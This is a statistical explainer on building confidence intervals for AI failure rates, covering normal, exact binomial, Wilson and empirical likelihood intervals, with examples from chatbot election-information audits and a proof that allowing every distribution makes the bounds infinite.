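# Confidence intervals for AI failure rates by empirical likelihood: known constraints, and why unrestricted distributions give trivial bounds

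## Failure rates, samples and what a confidence interval promises

An evaluation of an AI system measures how often it fails on a limited number of tasks, but readers usually want to know how often it fails across all tasks of that kind. A confidence interval is a range of values for this overall failure rate. Statisticians judge a method for computing intervals by how often its intervals would contain the true rate if someone repeated the evaluation with fresh samples. Many methods assume that outcomes follow a particular family of distributions, such as the normal. Empirical likelihood does not assume a family. It reweights the outcomes in the sample, and its interval contains every average that some sufficiently likely reweighting can produce.

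The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good published a typical failure rate shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of AI answers to questions about voting logistics in an October sample were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. According to the announcement, the whole collection contained 151,872 answers from seven products, on topics from candidates' backgrounds to projected winners. The announcement does not state how many voting-logistics answers the 13.9% is based on.

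The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on that count. Ten wrong answers in 72 come to 13.9%, and so do 139 in 1,000 and 1,390 in 10,000. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives roughly 6% to 22% for the sample of 72, 12% to 16% for the sample of 1,000 and 13% to 15% for the sample of 10,000. Using 151,872 as the sample size would give a margin of under 0.2 percentage points, but this would be wrong because most of those answers had nothing to do with voting logistics.

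### Outcomes and populations

Some audits do supply the count. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six AI models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states, so each model gave 150 answers in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete in 89.3% of its answers, so it failed in 16 of the 150.

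An outcome is the graded result of one task, which here means one answer that analysts had compared with official sources. The evaluator decides which outcomes count as failures, and that decision can change the failure rate more than any statistical refinement. Across the six models, 29% of the English answers were not both accurate and complete, but only 12% were outdated or inaccurate. Most of the rest of that 29% had the core answer right but left out something a voter would need. Gardner also reports a second, stricter figure for the October sample: 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

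The population is the full set of possible outcomes that the sample represents. The failure rate is the probability that an outcome drawn from it is a failure. For the 16 in 150, the population is narrower than "questions voters ask chatbots". De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly for recent rule changes and litigation, and they warn against reading the results as typical of the country. They ran each prompt once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use. They also did not draw the questions at random, so computing an interval requires imagining a large stock of similar questions from which these came. The interval then covers the error from drawing a limited sample from that stock, but not any difference between the stock and what real voters ask.

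A population can also change during a study. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports verifiable errors in 6.9% of 216 Google AI answers and 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers from autumn 2025, then none in 402 answers from early 2026. During the later round, Google began to replace its written summaries for election queries with lists of links, and all 79 answers collected through one browsing profile were such lists. These lists contain almost no factual claims that could be wrong, so the drop to zero is due partly to the change in format and partly to better answers.

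Standard formulas assume that outcomes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Seven of the 15 questions in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* were the same in every state, which makes independence less plausible. Such dependence usually makes the true uncertainty larger than the formulas give.

### Yes-or-no failures, severity and losses

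The simplest outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The average of these outcomes over the population is the failure rate, so any method for averages also works for failure rates.

Evaluators can also grade severity on a scale from 0 to 1. If an evaluator scored the election answers 0 for accurate, 0.5 for incomplete and 1 for outdated or inaccurate, the mean severity across the six models would be about 0.20 (half of the 16% that were incomplete, plus the 12% that were outdated or inaccurate). The 0.5 is a judgement about harm, and another evaluator might pick 0.2. Both 0/1 failures and graded severity have a known range, because by definition they lie between 0 and 1.

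A loss in dollars has no such ceiling. Suppose that one task in 1,000 ends in an accident. A sample of 200 tasks will miss the accident with probability $0.999^{200}$, about 82%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the missed accident can add at most 0.001 to the true mean. In dollars, the 200 observed losses are the same whatever the accident costs, but it adds 1,000 dollars to the true mean loss per task if it costs a million dollars, and a million dollars if it costs a billion.

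### Six failures in 200 tasks

Suppose an evaluator draws 200 tasks at random from an AI agent's request log, has the agent attempt each one, and finds 6 failures. The observed failure rate is 3%. Which true rates are compatible with it?

One way to compare candidate rates is by their likelihood, the probability that a candidate gives to the sample that actually turned up. Probabilities of independent outcomes multiply, so a true rate $p$ gives 6 failures and 194 successes the likelihood

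$$L(p) = p^{6}(1-p)^{194}.$$

This is largest at $p = 0.03$, the observed rate. The number itself is minuscule and shrinks with every further task, so statisticians look at a likelihood ratio, one likelihood divided by another. Against the best-fitting rate, the ratio is

$$R(p) = \left(\frac{p}{0.03}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{1-p}{0.97}\right)^{194}.$$

At a true rate of 5% the ratio is 0.38, so the sample would be a bit more than a third as probable as it is at 3%. At 10% the ratio is about 0.0007. A natural interval keeps every rate whose ratio stays above some cut-off, and empirical likelihood carries the same idea over to outcomes that are not 0 or 1. (A ratio of 0.38 does not mean a 38% chance that the true rate is 5%. Probabilities for the rate itself require a prior distribution, and with it a Bayesian analysis.)

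The cut-off depends on the desired coverage, which is the probability, over repeated samples, that the interval contains the true rate. The true rate is fixed, but the interval varies with the sample. If a method has 95% coverage, its intervals contain the true rate in 95% of samples in the long run.

People, including specialists, often misread this. The plain-language summary of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a paper about these intervals, wrongly describes a 95% interval as the range where a model's score would fall in 95% of repeated runs. A second sample of the same size has its own sampling error, so under the normal approximation its score lands inside the first sample's 95% interval only about 83% of the time.

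### The normal interval

The interval that most evaluators report comes from the central limit theorem (the "CLT" of that title). The theorem concerns averages of i.i.d. outcomes with finite variance: as the sample grows, the distribution of the average approaches a normal curve, whatever the distribution of the single outcomes. For 0/1 outcomes the estimated standard error, or typical sampling error of the observed rate $\hat p$, is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. A normal variable stays within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time, so the interval for 6 failures in 200 is

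$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} = 0.03 \pm 0.0236,$$

or about 0.6% to 5.4%. The same arithmetic puts GPT-5.5's 16 failures in 150 at 5.7% to 15.6%.

The formula is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero, as developers hope it will be. With one to three failures in 200 tasks, the lower end of the interval is a negative rate. With no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0. For the 402 election answers, which contained no errors, the formula would imply that the true error rate is exactly zero.

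Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how far the coverage of normal intervals falls short in small evaluations. They simulated the data so that they knew the true success rates. They drew 100 rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). This gave 80,000 datasets, and they repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds. For every dataset they computed several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true rate.

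Even with 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, computed by resampling the data with replacement (here 10,000 times), also contained it less often than their stated level. Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to their stated level at all sample sizes. So did Wilson intervals, which refine the normal interval by computing the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one.

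The simulation's 2.5-point shortfall considerably understates the problem for rare failures. The 92.5% coverage is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and few deployed systems fail half the time. At a true failure rate of 1%, a sample of 100 tasks contains no failures with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37%. In all of those samples the normal interval is the single point 0, which misses the true rate, so its coverage at that rate is about 63%.

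### The exact binomial interval

Clopper and Pearson proposed an alternative in 1934 that uses no normal curve. The number of failures in 200 i.i.d. tasks follows a binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of every count for any true rate $p$. To find the upper end of the interval, raise $p$ until a count of six or fewer has a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{200}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{200-k} = 0.025.$$

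The solution is about 6.4%, a rate that would produce nearly 13 failures on average. The lower end is the value of $p$ at which a count of six or more has a probability of 2.5%. This is about 1.1%, which would produce about two failures on average. In the Python library SciPy, `binomtest(6, 200).proportion_ci(0.95, "exact")` computes both ends.

So the exact interval runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, where the normal interval ran from 0.6% to 5.4%. It rightly extends further above the observed 3% than below it, because a rate this close to zero has much less room to fall than to rise. If a company deploys only when the interval excludes a failure rate of 6%, the agent passes with the normal interval but fails with the exact one. For the 402 election answers with no errors, the exact interval runs from 0 to 0.9%, provided the answers can be treated as i.i.d.

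The interval's coverage of the true failure rate $p$ is at least 95% by construction. The upper end falls below $p$ only when the observed number of failures is so low that, if the rate is $p$, a count that low or lower has a probability under 2.5%. This therefore happens in under 2.5% of samples. By the same reasoning, the lower end falls above $p$ in under 2.5% of samples. The interval therefore misses $p$ in at most 5% of samples, for any true rate and any number of tasks.

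The exact interval's guarantee makes it wider. Counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities cannot equal 2.5% at every rate, and coverage is usually above 95%. Bowyer and colleagues therefore consider the exact interval too conservative in practice and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For 6 failures in 200, the Wilson interval is 1.4% to 6.4%, so the choice hardly affects the upper end. It can matter more at very low rates. If the true rate is 0.088%, a sample of 200 tasks contains at least one failure about 16% of the time, and the Wilson interval then lies entirely above the true rate, so its coverage is 84%. The simulation averages coverage over evenly spread rates, so a dip like this barely changes its result. The dip may be acceptable to an evaluator who wants intervals with about the stated coverage on average, but not to one who wants a bound with at least that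 coverage whatever the system's true rate. The second aim seems better for a safety claim about rare failures.

### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Statisticians call a method distribution-free when it does not require a parametric family, meaning a formula for the distribution with a few adjustable numbers. The term is used for two guarantees of very different strength.

Asymptotic coverage, the weaker property, means that for each fixed distribution, coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. The normal interval for a mean has this property for every distribution with a finite, nonzero variance. This does not ensure any particular coverage at 200 tasks, or at any other sample size. Guaranteed coverage, the stronger property, means coverage of at least 95% for every distribution in a named class and at every sample size.

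The statement "for every distribution, coverage approaches 95%" means that each distribution has its own large enough sample size. It is easily misread as saying that one sample size is enough for all of them. For example, if the true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, 99% of samples of 200 tasks contain no failure. The normal interval is then the single point 0, which misses the true rate, so coverage is about 1%. A larger sample would fix this for that rate, but at any sample size, some smaller rate still has coverage of about 1%. With two million tasks, this happens at a rate 10,000 times smaller.

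When outcomes are 0 or 1, an evaluator can easily get a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage at any sample size. The failure rate fully determines a distribution on 0 and 1, so the binomial model includes every possible distribution. The exact binomial interval is therefore both parametric and distribution-free, and it assumes only i.i.d. sampling. Graded severity is harder because a distribution between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many shapes, and no model with a few parameters includes them all. Empirical likelihood uses the same method for all of these shapes, but in its standard form its coverage guarantee is only asymptotic.

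## How the empirical likelihood interval is built

A candidate mean severity, unlike a candidate failure rate, does not determine how probable the sample is. Many mixtures of mild and serious failures have a mean severity of 0.04, and the sample's probability differs between them. Owen (1988), in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional*, compared whole distributions and judged each mean by whichever distribution with that mean makes the sample most probable.

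Thomas and Grunkemeier had used the same kind of ratio in 1975 for survival probabilities, with data in which some lifetimes are known only to exceed a certain time. Their intervals can be asymmetric and always stay between 0 and 1, but Owen describes their argument for the coverage as heuristic. In his own paper, Owen proved the coverage result for means. Li later showed, in *On nonparametric likelihood ratio estimation of survival probabilities for censored data* (1995), that Thomas and Grunkemeier's ratio follows from considering all possible survival curves.

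### Reweighting the sample

Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the outcomes of $n$ tasks. A candidate distribution gives probability $w_i$ to the $i$-th observation, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. All the probability therefore goes to values that occurred in the sample, a rule without which the interval for a mean could be infinite. The draws are independent, so the likelihood of the sample under these weights is the product of the $w_i$. Equal weights of $1/n$ make this product as large as possible. The empirical likelihood ratio compares the two:

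$$R(w) = \frac{\prod_i w_i}{\prod_i (1/n)} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} n w_i.$$

With two observations, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give a ratio of $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.36. A weight of zero on any observation makes the ratio zero.

Many sets of weights can produce the same mean $\mu$. The ratio for $\mu$ is the largest one among them,

$$R(\mu) = \max\Big\{\prod_{i=1}^{n} n w_i \;:\; w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1,\ \sum_i w_i X_i = \mu\Big\},$$

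and the confidence interval contains every $\mu$ for which $R(\mu)$ is at least some cut-off $c$. There are no gaps in it: if two means pass the cut-off, averages of their weights produce every mean in between, and those averages pass as well.

Evaluations usually contain many tied outcomes, such as 194 tasks without a failure. The formula gives each of these tasks its own weight, although a distribution has only one probability for the value 0. Owen proved that using separate weights doesn't change the interval, because the product is largest when tied observations share their total probability equally.

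### Solving for the weights

The definition asks for a maximum over $n$ weights, but only one unknown number remains after some calculus. Maximising $R$ is the same as maximising its logarithm, $\sum \log(n w_i)$. The standard method for a maximum under constraints adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, here $\lambda$ for the mean and $\gamma$ for the total:

$$G = \sum_i \log(n w_i) - n\lambda \sum_i w_i (X_i - \mu) + \gamma\Big(\sum_i w_i - 1\Big).$$

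At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero:

$$\frac{1}{w_i} - n\lambda (X_i - \mu) + \gamma = 0.$$

Now multiply this equation by $w_i$ and add up over all observations. The first term contributes $n$, the second contributes nothing because the weighted mean is $\mu$, and the third contributes $\gamma$. So $\gamma = -n$, and

$$w_i = \frac{1}{n\,\big(1 + \lambda (X_i - \mu)\big)}.$$

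The requirement that the weights have mean $\mu$ then fixes $\lambda$:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{X_i - \mu}{1 + \lambda (X_i - \mu)} = 0.$$

If $\mu$ is the sample mean, then $\lambda = 0$ and all weights stay at $1/n$. For a higher $\mu$, $\lambda$ is negative, which moves weight from low outcomes to high ones. The equation has exactly one solution for every $\mu$ strictly between the smallest and the largest observation, because its left side falls steadily from plus infinity to minus infinity as $\lambda$ increases through the range that keeps all weights positive. A computer can find $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving this range, and then search in the same way for the two means at which $R(\mu) = c$. The R package emplik has a function for the second search, and Zhou demonstrates it on several problems in *Examples of Constructing Confidence Interval by Likelihood Ratio Test*.

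### Where the cut-off comes from

Owen's Theorem 1 connects the cut-off $c$ to the coverage. It assumes that the outcomes are i.i.d., that their distribution is non-degenerate (more than one value is possible), and that the third moment $E|X|^3$ is finite. Then, for any fixed $c$ between 0 and 1, as $n$ grows,

$$P(\text{the interval contains the true mean}) \;\to\; P\big(\chi^2_1 \le -2\log c\big).$$

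Here $\chi^2_1$ is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, which is the square of a standard normal variable. It stays below $1.96^2 \approx 3.84$ with probability 95%. The 95% interval therefore contains every mean with

$$-2 \log R(\mu) \le 3.84, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad R(\mu) \ge 0.147.$$

Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that ordinary likelihood ratios have the same limit when the parametric model is correct. Owen thought it perhaps surprising that this result carries over to empirical likelihood. When the distribution is continuous, the weights amount to $n-1$ free parameters for $n$ observations, and maximum likelihood often fails when the number of parameters grows with the sample.

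The reason it works here is that the best weights are close to equal when $\mu$ is the true mean $\mu_0$. In that case $\lambda$ is small, roughly of size $1/\sqrt{n}$. Replacing $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ by $1-\varepsilon$ in the equation for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda \approx \frac{\bar X - \mu_0}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (X_i - \mu_0)^2,$$

where $\bar X$ is the sample mean. The formula for the weights turns $-2\log R(\mu_0)$ into $2\sum \log(1+\lambda(X_i-\mu_0))$. With $\log(1+\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon - \varepsilon^2/2$, this becomes

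$$-2\log R(\mu_0) \approx n\big(2\lambda(\bar X-\mu_0) - \lambda^2 S\big) = \frac{n(\bar X - \mu_0)^2}{S}.$$

The last expression is the square of the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, measured in standard errors. By the central limit theorem, that difference is approximately standard normal, so its square is approximately chi-squared.

Both approximations require $\lambda(X_i-\mu_0)$ to be small for every observation. Owen assumed a finite third moment, which ensures that the largest observation eventually stays below $n^{1/3}$, too small to offset the shrinking $\lambda$. Owen's lectures *Empirical Likelihood* (2014) state the theorem with a finite variance instead. Failure indicators and severities between 0 and 1 meet both conditions.

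The interval therefore also agrees with the normal interval in large samples. Owen compared its precision with that of a correct parametric model. In large samples, empirical likelihood is as precise as the parametric model for binomial, Poisson, exponential and normal data. For the double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, its efficiency is 0.5, so it needs about twice as many observations as the parametric model for the same precision.

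### Six failures in 200, again

With 0/1 outcomes, a candidate rate $p$ requires the six failures to have a total weight of $p$, and the 194 successes the remaining $1-p$. Because tied observations share equally, each failure gets $p/6$ and each success $(1-p)/194$. The ratio is

$$R(p) = \left(\frac{200\,p}{6}\right)^{6}\left(\frac{200\,(1-p)}{194}\right)^{194}.$$

This is exactly the binomial likelihood ratio, since $6/200 = 0.03$ and $194/200 = 0.97$. At a candidate rate of 5%, the weight of each failure rises from 0.5% to 0.83%, and the weight of each success falls slightly. The ratio is again 0.38.

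The cut-off of 0.147 gives an interval from 1.2% to 6.0%. It extends 3.0 percentage points above the observed rate and 1.8 below it, while the normal interval extends 2.4 each way. The upper end is 5.99% before rounding, so a company that deploys only if the interval excludes 6% would deploy this agent by a margin of 0.01 percentage points.

If the true rate is 6%, a sample of 200 contains six or fewer failures 4.1% of the time, and the interval then lies entirely below the true rate. The sample contains 20 or more failures 1.8% of the time, and the interval then lies entirely above the true rate. Coverage is thus 94.1%, close to the stated level. But a one-sided claim that the failure rate is below the interval's upper end would be wrong in 4.1% of samples instead of 2.5%.

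With only six failures, the approximations behind the theorem are also rough. At a candidate rate of 5%, $-2\log R$ is 1.95, while the squared distance that should approximate it is 2.71.

For 0/1 data with both outcomes observed, then, empirical likelihood adds nothing to the binomial likelihood. Brown, Cai and DasGupta, in *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions*, study the same likelihood-ratio interval as one of four alternatives to the normal interval, without any need for weights on observations. (If a sample contains no failures, reweighting cannot produce any, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0.)

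### Graded outcomes

The method adds something new once outcomes have more than two values. Suppose the evaluator grades two of the six failures as serious, with severity 1, and the other four as partial, with severity 0.5. The mean severity is $(2 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.5)/200 = 0.02$.

A higher mean could now come from more weight on serious failures, on partial ones, or on both, and the formula for the weights determines the proportions. The 95% interval for the mean severity runs from 0.008 to 0.042. The weights at its upper end are as follows.

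| Outcome | Tasks | Share in the sample | Share at the upper end | Change in weight per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failure (0) | 194 | 97% | 94.3% | × 0.97 |
| Partial failure (0.5) | 4 | 2% | 2.9% | × 1.44 |
| Serious failure (1) | 2 | 1% | 2.8% | × 2.80 |

Serious failures gain the most because each unit of weight on them raises the mean more. Multiplying the last-column values for all 200 tasks gives 0.147, which is the cut-off. The normal interval for the same data runs from 0.003 to 0.037, so its upper end is about an eighth lower than that of the empirical likelihood interval.

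The method does not require choosing the number of grades in advance, so the same code handles a rubric with three levels and a continuous score with 200 different values. With three fixed grades, one could still call the analysis parametric, since a distribution on three values has only two free parameters. The same code can also use known population averages, because each one adds a condition on the same weights.

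### The ratio as a bet and as a distance

The equation for $\lambda$ has a second use. Its left side is the derivative of $\sum_i \log(1+\lambda(X_i-\mu))$ with respect to $\lambda$, and this sum has a single peak, so the solution is the point where the sum is largest. Since the sum at that point equals $-\log R(\mu)$,

$$-\log R(\mu) = \max_{\lambda} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + \lambda (X_i - \mu)\big).$$

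This is the dual form, which replaces a search over $n$ constrained weights with a search over one number. It also makes it easy to check that a mean lies outside the interval, because any permitted $\lambda$ for which the sum exceeds 1.92 proves this, even if another $\lambda$ gives a larger sum.

In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) interpret the dual form as a gambler's bets against the claim that the mean is $\mu$. Each outcome multiplies the gambler's money by $1+\lambda(X_i-\mu)$. If the claim is true, this factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. Against a claimed failure rate of 10%, the best constant bet on the 200 tasks has $\lambda = -0.78$. The gambler gains 7.8% on every success, loses 70% on every failure, and turns one dollar into about 1,490 dollars. This final amount is $1/R(0.10)$,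 so a lower ratio means that the best constant bet against the claim would have won more money.

However, the best bet is known only in hindsight, and some bet would usually have made money even against a true claim. The chi-squared cut-off accounts for this approximately in large samples. Gao and colleagues instead spread the money over a range of bets fixed in advance, which gives a guarantee at every sample size.

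A different reading treats the ratio as a distance between distributions. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of one distribution from another is the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, with the average taken under the first. From equal weights to the weights $w$ it is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\frac{1/n}{w_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -2\log R = 2nD.$$

The 95% interval therefore contains every mean that some reweighting gives with a divergence of at most $1.92/n$, which is 0.0096 for 200 tasks. A small shift in the mean requires a divergence proportional to the square of the shift, so a limit that shrinks like $1/n$ produces an interval whose width shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, as for the normal interval.

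The divergence is not symmetric. Reversing its arguments gives $\sum w_i\log(nw_i)$, and minimising this is a related method called exponential empirical likelihood. Owen places both divergences in a larger family of distances that all have a chi-squared limit.

### Owen's simulation

The theorem does not show how well the interval works in small samples, so Owen tested it on a case he expected to be hard. He drew 1,000 samples of 20 observations from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This distribution has a mean of 1, but most of its values are well below 1 and a few are much larger. For each sample he computed 90% intervals by several methods. Student's $t$ is the normal interval with a somewhat larger multiplier for small samples. The percentile bootstrap takes its endpoints from the spread of resampled means, and two other bootstrap versions correct these endpoints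 for bias. The bootstrap $t$ uses resampling to replace the multiplier in Student's formula.

| Method | Coverage (stated: 90%) | Intervals entirely above the true mean | Intervals entirely below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 83.4% | 23 | 150 |
| Bias-corrected bootstrap | 83.6% | 36 | 135 |
| Student's $t$ | 84.6% | 13 | 148 |
| Bias-corrected accelerated bootstrap | 85.2% | 50 | 105 |
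| Empirical likelihood | 87.9% | 7 | 121 |
| Bootstrap $t$ | 89.7% | 38 | 72 |
| Empirical likelihood, bootstrap cut-off | 91.3% | 5 | 89 |

(The coverage figures include an adjustment of 0.7 points for the luck of the draw, which Owen estimated from an interval whose true coverage he knew. Their standard errors are about one point.)

Empirical likelihood with the chi-squared cut-off did better than Student's $t$ and three of the four bootstrap intervals, but its coverage was still about two points below 90%. The last two columns, which count the misses on each side, matter more for safety claims. A well-balanced 90% interval would miss about 50 times on each side. The empirical likelihood interval was too low 121 times, so an evaluator who used its upper end as a bound on a mean loss would have been wrong 12% of the time instead of 5%. This tends to happen when a sample contains none of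 the rare large values, and it affects all the methods to some degree.

### Correcting the cut-off

One of the two main ways to improve the cut-off of 3.84 is Bartlett correction, a simple adjustment known from parametric likelihood. DiCiccio, Hall and Romano (1991) showed in *Empirical Likelihood is Bartlett-Correctable* that it also works for empirical likelihood. In a finite sample, the average of $-2\log R$ at the true mean is about $1+b/n$, whereas a chi-squared variable has an average of 1, so the correction multiplies the cut-off by $1+b/n$. The coverage error then shrinks like $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. According to Owen, empirical likelihood is the only member of the family of distances for which this works.

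For a mean, $b = \kappa/2 - \gamma^2/3$, where $\gamma$ is the skewness of the outcomes and $\kappa$ is their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. The value of $b$ is 1.5 for normal data and 4.83 for the distribution in Owen's simulation. An evaluator has to estimate $b$ from the sample, and Liu and Chen (2010), in *Adjusted Empirical Likelihood with High-Order Precision*, found that the usual estimate is far too low, averaging 1.59 in samples of 20 from Owen's distribution. Their 95% intervals had 89.3% coverage without correction, 90.4% with the estimated $b$ and 92.2% with the true $b$, so a better rate of convergence evidently does not ensure a good interval at 20 observations.

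A more basic problem is that Bartlett correction is hard to justify except for continuous scores. Liu and Chen prove the faster rate under a smoothness assumption, Cramér's condition, which no discrete distribution meets, so their proof covers neither 0/1 failures nor a three-level rubric. Frydenberg and Jensen argued from numerical studies in 1989 that the correction does not in general improve the error rate for discrete data. For 6 failures in 200, the formula gives $b = 5.6$, and the correction moves the upper end of the interval from 5.99% to 6.04%. The company with the 6% limit would then have to reject the agent, but its decision should not depend on the correction.

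The second way is to estimate the cut-off by resampling, as in the last row of Owen's table. One draws new samples of size $n$ from the observed outcomes, computes $-2\log R$ for each at the original sample mean, and replaces 3.84 with the 95th percentile of the results. Owen considers this the best available calibration and says that the benefits of Bartlett correction appear slowly as $n$ grows. In the simulations in *Inferences about the Population Mean*, bootstrap $t$ intervals also generally had better coverage in small samples than Bartlett-corrected empirical likelihood.

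However, resampling can give a useless cut-off when failures are rare. With 2 failures in 200 tasks, about 13% of the new samples contain no failures. No reweighting of such a sample can reach the original mean of 1%, so its $-2\log R$ is infinite. Since this happens in more than 5% of the new samples, the cut-off is also infinite, and the interval includes every failure rate between 0 and 1.

Evidence from AI evaluations also counts against resampling in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared interval methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, using simulated scores and subsets of real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals had less than their stated coverage almost everywhere, except for a smoothed version for graded scores. Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for 0/1 outcomes and, for continuous scores, a $t$ interval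 on the log-odds scale, which also stays between 0 and 1. Both are simpler than empirical likelihood for an evaluation of that size with no outside information to add.

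## Why allowing every distribution makes the interval infinite

The interval for a mean has finite ends because candidate distributions may put probability only on observed values. Owen showed that if every distribution on the real line were allowed, with the same likelihood ratio and cut-off, the interval would be the whole real line for any sample. The rule still looks odd, since we wouldn't expect 200 tasks to produce every loss an AI agent can cause.

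### A small probability of a very large loss

Suppose an evaluator records the loss in dollars on each of $n = 200$ tasks. Let $\hat F$ be the distribution that gives each observed loss a weight of 1/200. Now take a small probability $\varepsilon$ away from the observed losses and put it on a single value $M$ that did not occur:

$$F_{\varepsilon,M} = (1-\varepsilon)\hat F + \varepsilon\,\delta_M,$$

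where $\delta_M$ is the distribution that always gives $M$. Each observed loss now has a weight of $(1-\varepsilon)/200$ instead of 1/200, so the likelihood ratio is $(1-\varepsilon)^{200}$. The value $M$ does not appear in this expression, because the likelihood depends only on the probabilities of losses that occurred. (If $M$ equals one of the observed losses, that loss gains weight and the ratio is higher, so $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is a lower limit in general.)

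The mean, however, does depend on $M$. It moves from the sample mean $\bar X$ to

$$\bar X + \varepsilon\,(M - \bar X).$$

The 95% interval keeps every candidate with a ratio of at least 0.147. Solving $(1-\varepsilon)^{200} = 0.147$ gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.0096$, so the candidate may put up to 0.96% of its probability on $M$. This adds about $9,600 to the mean loss per task if $M$ is $1 million, and about $9.6 million if $M$ is $1 billion. For any proposed upper end of the interval, a large enough $M$ gives a higher mean at the same ratio. If outcomes can also be negative, as profits and losses can, putting probability on a large negative value removes the lower end too.

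The quantity $(1-\varepsilon)^{200}$ is also the probability that 200 tasks contain no accident if each task has an accident with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.96\%$ this probability is 14.7%, so an accident-free sample would not be very surprising, and it is reasonable to keep 0.96% among the candidate accident probabilities. The problem arises when we multiply this probability by the loss from an accident, because 200 ordinary losses contain no information about how large that loss would be.

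More data do not make the interval finite. The largest permitted $\varepsilon$ is about $1.92/n$. For two million tasks that is about one in a million, but an accident costing $10 billion then adds the same $9,600 to the mean. Changing the cut-off does not help either, because some positive $\varepsilon$ passes any cut-off below 1. Bartlett correction and resampling only change the cut-off, so they also leave the interval infinite.

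### A theorem about every method

Owen's argument covers only one method, but Bahadur and Savage (1956) had already proved in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* that no method with guaranteed coverage can do better.

Suppose a method gives an upper limit of $50 for the mean loss whenever 200 sampled tasks cause no loss. If an agent causes a $1.1 million accident in one task in 20,000 and no other losses, its mean loss is $55 per task. But 99% of samples of 200 tasks contain no accident, and the method gives a limit of $50 for all of these, so its coverage for this agent is at most about 1%. A limit of $5,000 would fail in the same way for an agent whose accidents cost 100 times as much. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* uses a two-valued distribution of this kind in its 2021 proof that no interval of limited length can capture the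 mean of an arbitrary distribution.

The general theorem is not limited to samples without losses. It applies to any class of distributions that meets three conditions, which Jain, Hickernell and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo*, restate as follows:

- Every distribution in the class has a finite mean.
- For every real number $m$, some distribution in the class has mean $m$.
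- The class is closed under mixing: if $F$ and $G$ belong to it, so does the distribution that draws from $F$ with some fixed probability and from $G$ otherwise.

Suppose a method's interval $C$ contains the true mean with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every distribution in such a class. Then, under each of these distributions, $C$ contains any given number $m$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, if an agent's true mean loss is $10, a valid 95% interval must contain $1 million at least 95% of the time, and the same is true of minus $1 million.

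Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give a short proof for the class of all distributions with a finite mean. Let $F$ have mean $\mu$, and let $m$ be a larger number. Mix $F$ with a far value $M$,

$$G = (1-\varepsilon)F + \varepsilon\,\delta_M, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{m-\mu}{M-\mu},$$

so that $G$ has mean $m$. Because the method is valid for $G$, its interval contains $m$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ when the data come from $G$. But the far value is absent from $n$ draws with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at least $1-n\varepsilon$, and the draws are then an ordinary sample from $F$. Switching from $G$ to $F$ can therefore lower the probability by at most $n\varepsilon$:

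$$P_F(m \in C) \;\ge\; P_G(m \in C) - n\varepsilon \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-n\varepsilon.$$

Since $M$ has no upper limit, we can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like, and the last term disappears. For an $m$ below $\mu$, the same proof works with $M$ far below zero. In the example with a mean loss of $10 and $m$ equal to $1 million, an $M$ of $200 billion makes $\varepsilon$ one in 200,000. With 200 tasks, the interval must then contain $1 million in at least 94.9% of samples, and a larger $M$ brings this bound closer to 95%.

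The expected length of a valid interval is therefore infinite. Valid methods exist, but they are useless. One doesn't use the data at all, and returns the whole real line with probability 95% and an empty interval otherwise.

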